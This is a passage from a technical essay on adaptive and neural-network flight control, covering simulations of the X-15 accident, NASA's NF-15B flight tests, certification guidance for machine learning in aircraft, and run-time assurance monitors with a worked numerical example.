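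In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the accident in a computer simulation, described in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the top of the climb and spun. The MH-96's gain also began to oscillate. The researchers conclude that the failure changed the aircraft's dynamics so much that the MH-96, though adaptive, could not find adequate gains.

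The simulation shows that a sudden loss of control effectiveness could have caused a similar accident. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967, because it assumes the 80 per cent loss and replaces the pilot with a simple automatic controller. Without a pilot, it leaves out the misread instrument and the reassurance from the ground, which are central to the NASA reconstruction. It also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

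In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) return to the accident in simulation, replacing the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. The design adds an adaptive correction to a conventional gain-scheduled controller, and its stability proof accounts for the limits on control-surface deflection. The new controller completed the simulated flight despite the same failure.

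According to the 2008 paper, every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated failure is not enough to support that claim. The paper also gives a limit on how far the actuators could move the control surfaces but none on how fast, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum rate before the aircraft broke up.

### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose controller adjusted the weights of small neural networks in flight. This was also adaptive control, since the weights changed in response to tracking errors, without a reward or a critic. A conventional controller calculated the surface commands, and the networks added corrections when the aircraft did not respond as intended.

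Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe tests with a simulated jam in the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With the jam, a pitch command produced only half the usual pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower numbers are better and ratings below 4 fall in the best standard level. Both gave the aircraft a 2 for fine tracking without the simulated jam.

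| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. It generally improved the pitch response, but twice it left pilot B prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Pilot A's two ratings without adaptation show that the pilots were learning to fly the damaged aircraft themselves, which left less for the networks to improve.

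For small manoeuvres, the aircraft behaved almost identically with all three jams, so the differences in Pilot B's results came largely from what the networks had learned. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights from the end of each flight, froze them in a linear model, and changed one at a time. In one of the two bad cases, the main cause was a weight that fed roll rate into the pitch command. Another weight, in the roll network, could have compensated if it had grown.

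The correction failed to grow because engineers had made the networks ignore any error inside a "dead zone", a safeguard against learning from insignificant errors. They set the dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors stayed within it even while the pilot was struggling with the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction but made the networks more sensitive to insignificant errors.

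Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, explain that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded under the learning method. Yet with a jammed stabilator, the average rating for fine tracking worsened from 4 to 5 when the networks were on. This figure is rough because there were only two pilots. A bounded error can still oscillate, and a pilot may find an aircraft hard to fly while the error is still small.

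Burken and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to one of the networks' inputs, which came from the same tracking error that drove the learning. The weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. Corrections also reached the flight computer 50 to 63 milliseconds late, and the delay caused errors that made the weight grow further. The team removed the input, simplified the dead zones, slowed the learning and made unused weights decay. In later flights, the new version performed significantly better than the old one and the controller without adaptation.

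This success matters as much as the earlier failure because it shows that adaptation can help a real aircraft with a simulated fault. However, the engineers needed flight data to find out which version would help.

### What certification asks of software

Civil certification requires evidence that a design meets its requirements. Engineers begin with requirements for the aircraft, derive more detailed ones for each system and piece of software, and write code to meet them. For critical software, they must be able to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and each requirement to a repeatable test. The evidence applies to a particular configuration, so a later change requires a new assessment.

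A neural network is hard to certify even if it never changes in flight. The program that runs it is short and easy to trace, but most of its behaviour depends on the weights. Dally and van Kampen's attitude controller has about 5,000 parameters, and no engineer could identify which ones implement "recover from a jammed rudder". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlines what a new standard would need before machine learning could be used in safety-critical systems.

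Tests of a frozen policy without a memory are repeatable, though they cover only some of the possible inputs. *WG 114*, a web page of the European standards group EUROCAE, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for such a policy.

In-flight learning can take away that repeatability. Two Citation trials at almost the same speed and altitude, for example, ended with very different controllers.

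Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FAA, the US regulator, had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace. They list several obstacles, including undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools. The Citation's specifications, which had no numerical thresholds, are an example of undefined specifications.

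The best-known recent flights do not contradict their statement. The Citation's learner, the agents on the X-62A and Centaur on the Gripen all flew as test software with a pilot able to take over. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the agency chose an adaptive controller based partly on ideas from the X-15 for its Space Launch System, which is a rocket, not a civil aircraft.

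### Frozen and learning systems in current guidance

EASA, the European regulator, published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Konatala and colleagues note that the European guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones like their controller. The concept paper also assumes that training ends before approval, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA followed it with a first proposal for rules in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change.

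By that distinction, a frozen SAC policy is a learned system, while iADP and the hybrid controllers are learning systems. Freezing a policy therefore removes one obstacle to certification, but the European concept paper still does not cover flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

In supervised learning, engineers train a network on examples with known correct answers, and an assessor can check whether those examples are accurate and cover the intended conditions. A policy trained in a simulator has no such set of correct answers, so the assessor would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead. This difference is a practical reason to treat reinforcement learning separately.

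A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is also writing an industry standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

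The committee's earlier work suggests that the standard may not help reinforcement learning much at first. Its guide to terminology, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), gives particular attention to supervised learning. Even if the standard is published, a regulator would still have to accept it as a way of meeting the rules and then assess each aircraft before certifying it.

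### Run-time assurance

Engineers could also use *run-time assurance* to avoid verifying every command a learned controller might give. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft while the learned controller flies it, and switches control to a conventional backup if the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, which can both be fixed and fairly simple, and they can replace the learned controller without repeating all of that work. Schoellig and colleagues list safety filters, a related technique that modifies unsafe commands, among the ways to obtain guarantees for some learned controllers.

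NASA's F-15 had a similar arrangement. The neural networks ran on a separate research processor, while the flight-critical processor contained limits and safety monitors. Engineers also limited the size of the weights. One pitch weight reached its limit during the formation flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved pitch tracking.

The one-variable aircraft shows what such a system can guarantee. Suppose the error in pitch rate must never exceed 20 degrees per second. The learned controller can increase it by at most 2 degrees per second in one step, even with the worst possible command, and the monitor needs three steps to complete the handover. It must therefore act when the error reaches

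20 − 3 × 2 = 14 degrees per second

The backup also has to work from there. Let it be the cautious controller that corrects a fifth of the estimated error at each step, and suppose that a constant disturbance adds 1 degree per second per step:

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.2·b/b̂)·x(t) + 1

On a healthy aircraft, b/b̂ is 1. An error of 20 falls to 17 after one step and eventually settles at 5. The aircraft stays within its limit whatever the learned controller does, and establishing this does not require examining the controller's weights.

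The guarantee depends on the monitor measuring the error correctly. If Adams's aircraft had carried such a monitor, the electrical disturbance might have affected its measurements as well as the pilot's instruments. The monitor also has to check the right quantities. The X-15's monitors checked for failed electronic components, but the gain could rise too far even when every component was working.

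The backup also needs enough time to recover the aircraft. In the X-15's final dive, only 17 seconds passed between the start of the oscillation and the break-up. An automatic monitor could have detected such a violent oscillation within a few seconds, but the backup would then have had to recover an aircraft that was already diving upside down. An earlier handover leaves more time for recovery but interrupts the learned controller more often when it is working correctly.

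The hardest assumption for fault tolerance is that the backup still works after the damage. The table shows where the error settles if the aircraft loses control effectiveness and the backup keeps using its old estimate b̂. The last column shows the same for a controller that corrects the same fifth of the error but has learned the new value of b, provided the control surface has enough travel.

| b/b̂ | Fixed backup | Controller that has learned b |
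|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5°/s | 5°/s |
| 0.5 | 10°/s | 5°/s |
| 0.2 | 25°/s, beyond the limit | 5°/s |
| −1 | Grows without limit | 5°/s |

When the aircraft has only a fifth of its control effectiveness left, it exceeds its limit under the backup controller but not under the adapted one. If a gust briefly pushed the error to 14, the monitor would hand control to the backup, even though only the adapted controller could keep the aircraft within its limits. When the controls work in reverse, this handover leads to a complete loss of control.

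The X-15 faced a version of this problem. Switching off all stability augmentation would have stopped the MH-96's oscillation, but NASA considered a successful re-entry from high altitude unlikely without augmentation. Switching to a fixed-gain backup would have been more promising. The MH-96 already had fixed-gain channels that NASA judged adequate for emergencies, but they ran alongside the adaptive channels instead of replacing them when the gain rose too high.

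On the Citation, the pilots monitored the controller and served as its backup, but the tests of whether they could recover used an intact aircraft. Teirlinck and van Kampen propose returning to the original SAC policy, but that backup may also be unable to cope with a damaged aircraft.

The F-15 is the opposite case. With the stabilator jammed, its conventional controller still earned ratings of mostly 3 and 4 without adaptation, so it would have been a good backup for that fault. But an aircraft with such a backup doesn't need a learner to survive. The learner can only make the aircraft easier to fly, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than recovering from otherwise fatal damage, the goal that motivates this research.

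Engineers could state the guarantee for a defined set of faults. In the one-variable example, the backup keeps the error within 20 degrees per second as long as at least a quarter of the control effectiveness remains. Engineers could verify the backup over that range before flight and give the learned controller complete freedom for faults within it. For worse damage, they would have to choose between a monitor that may hand control to a failing backup and one that leaves an unverified policy in control.
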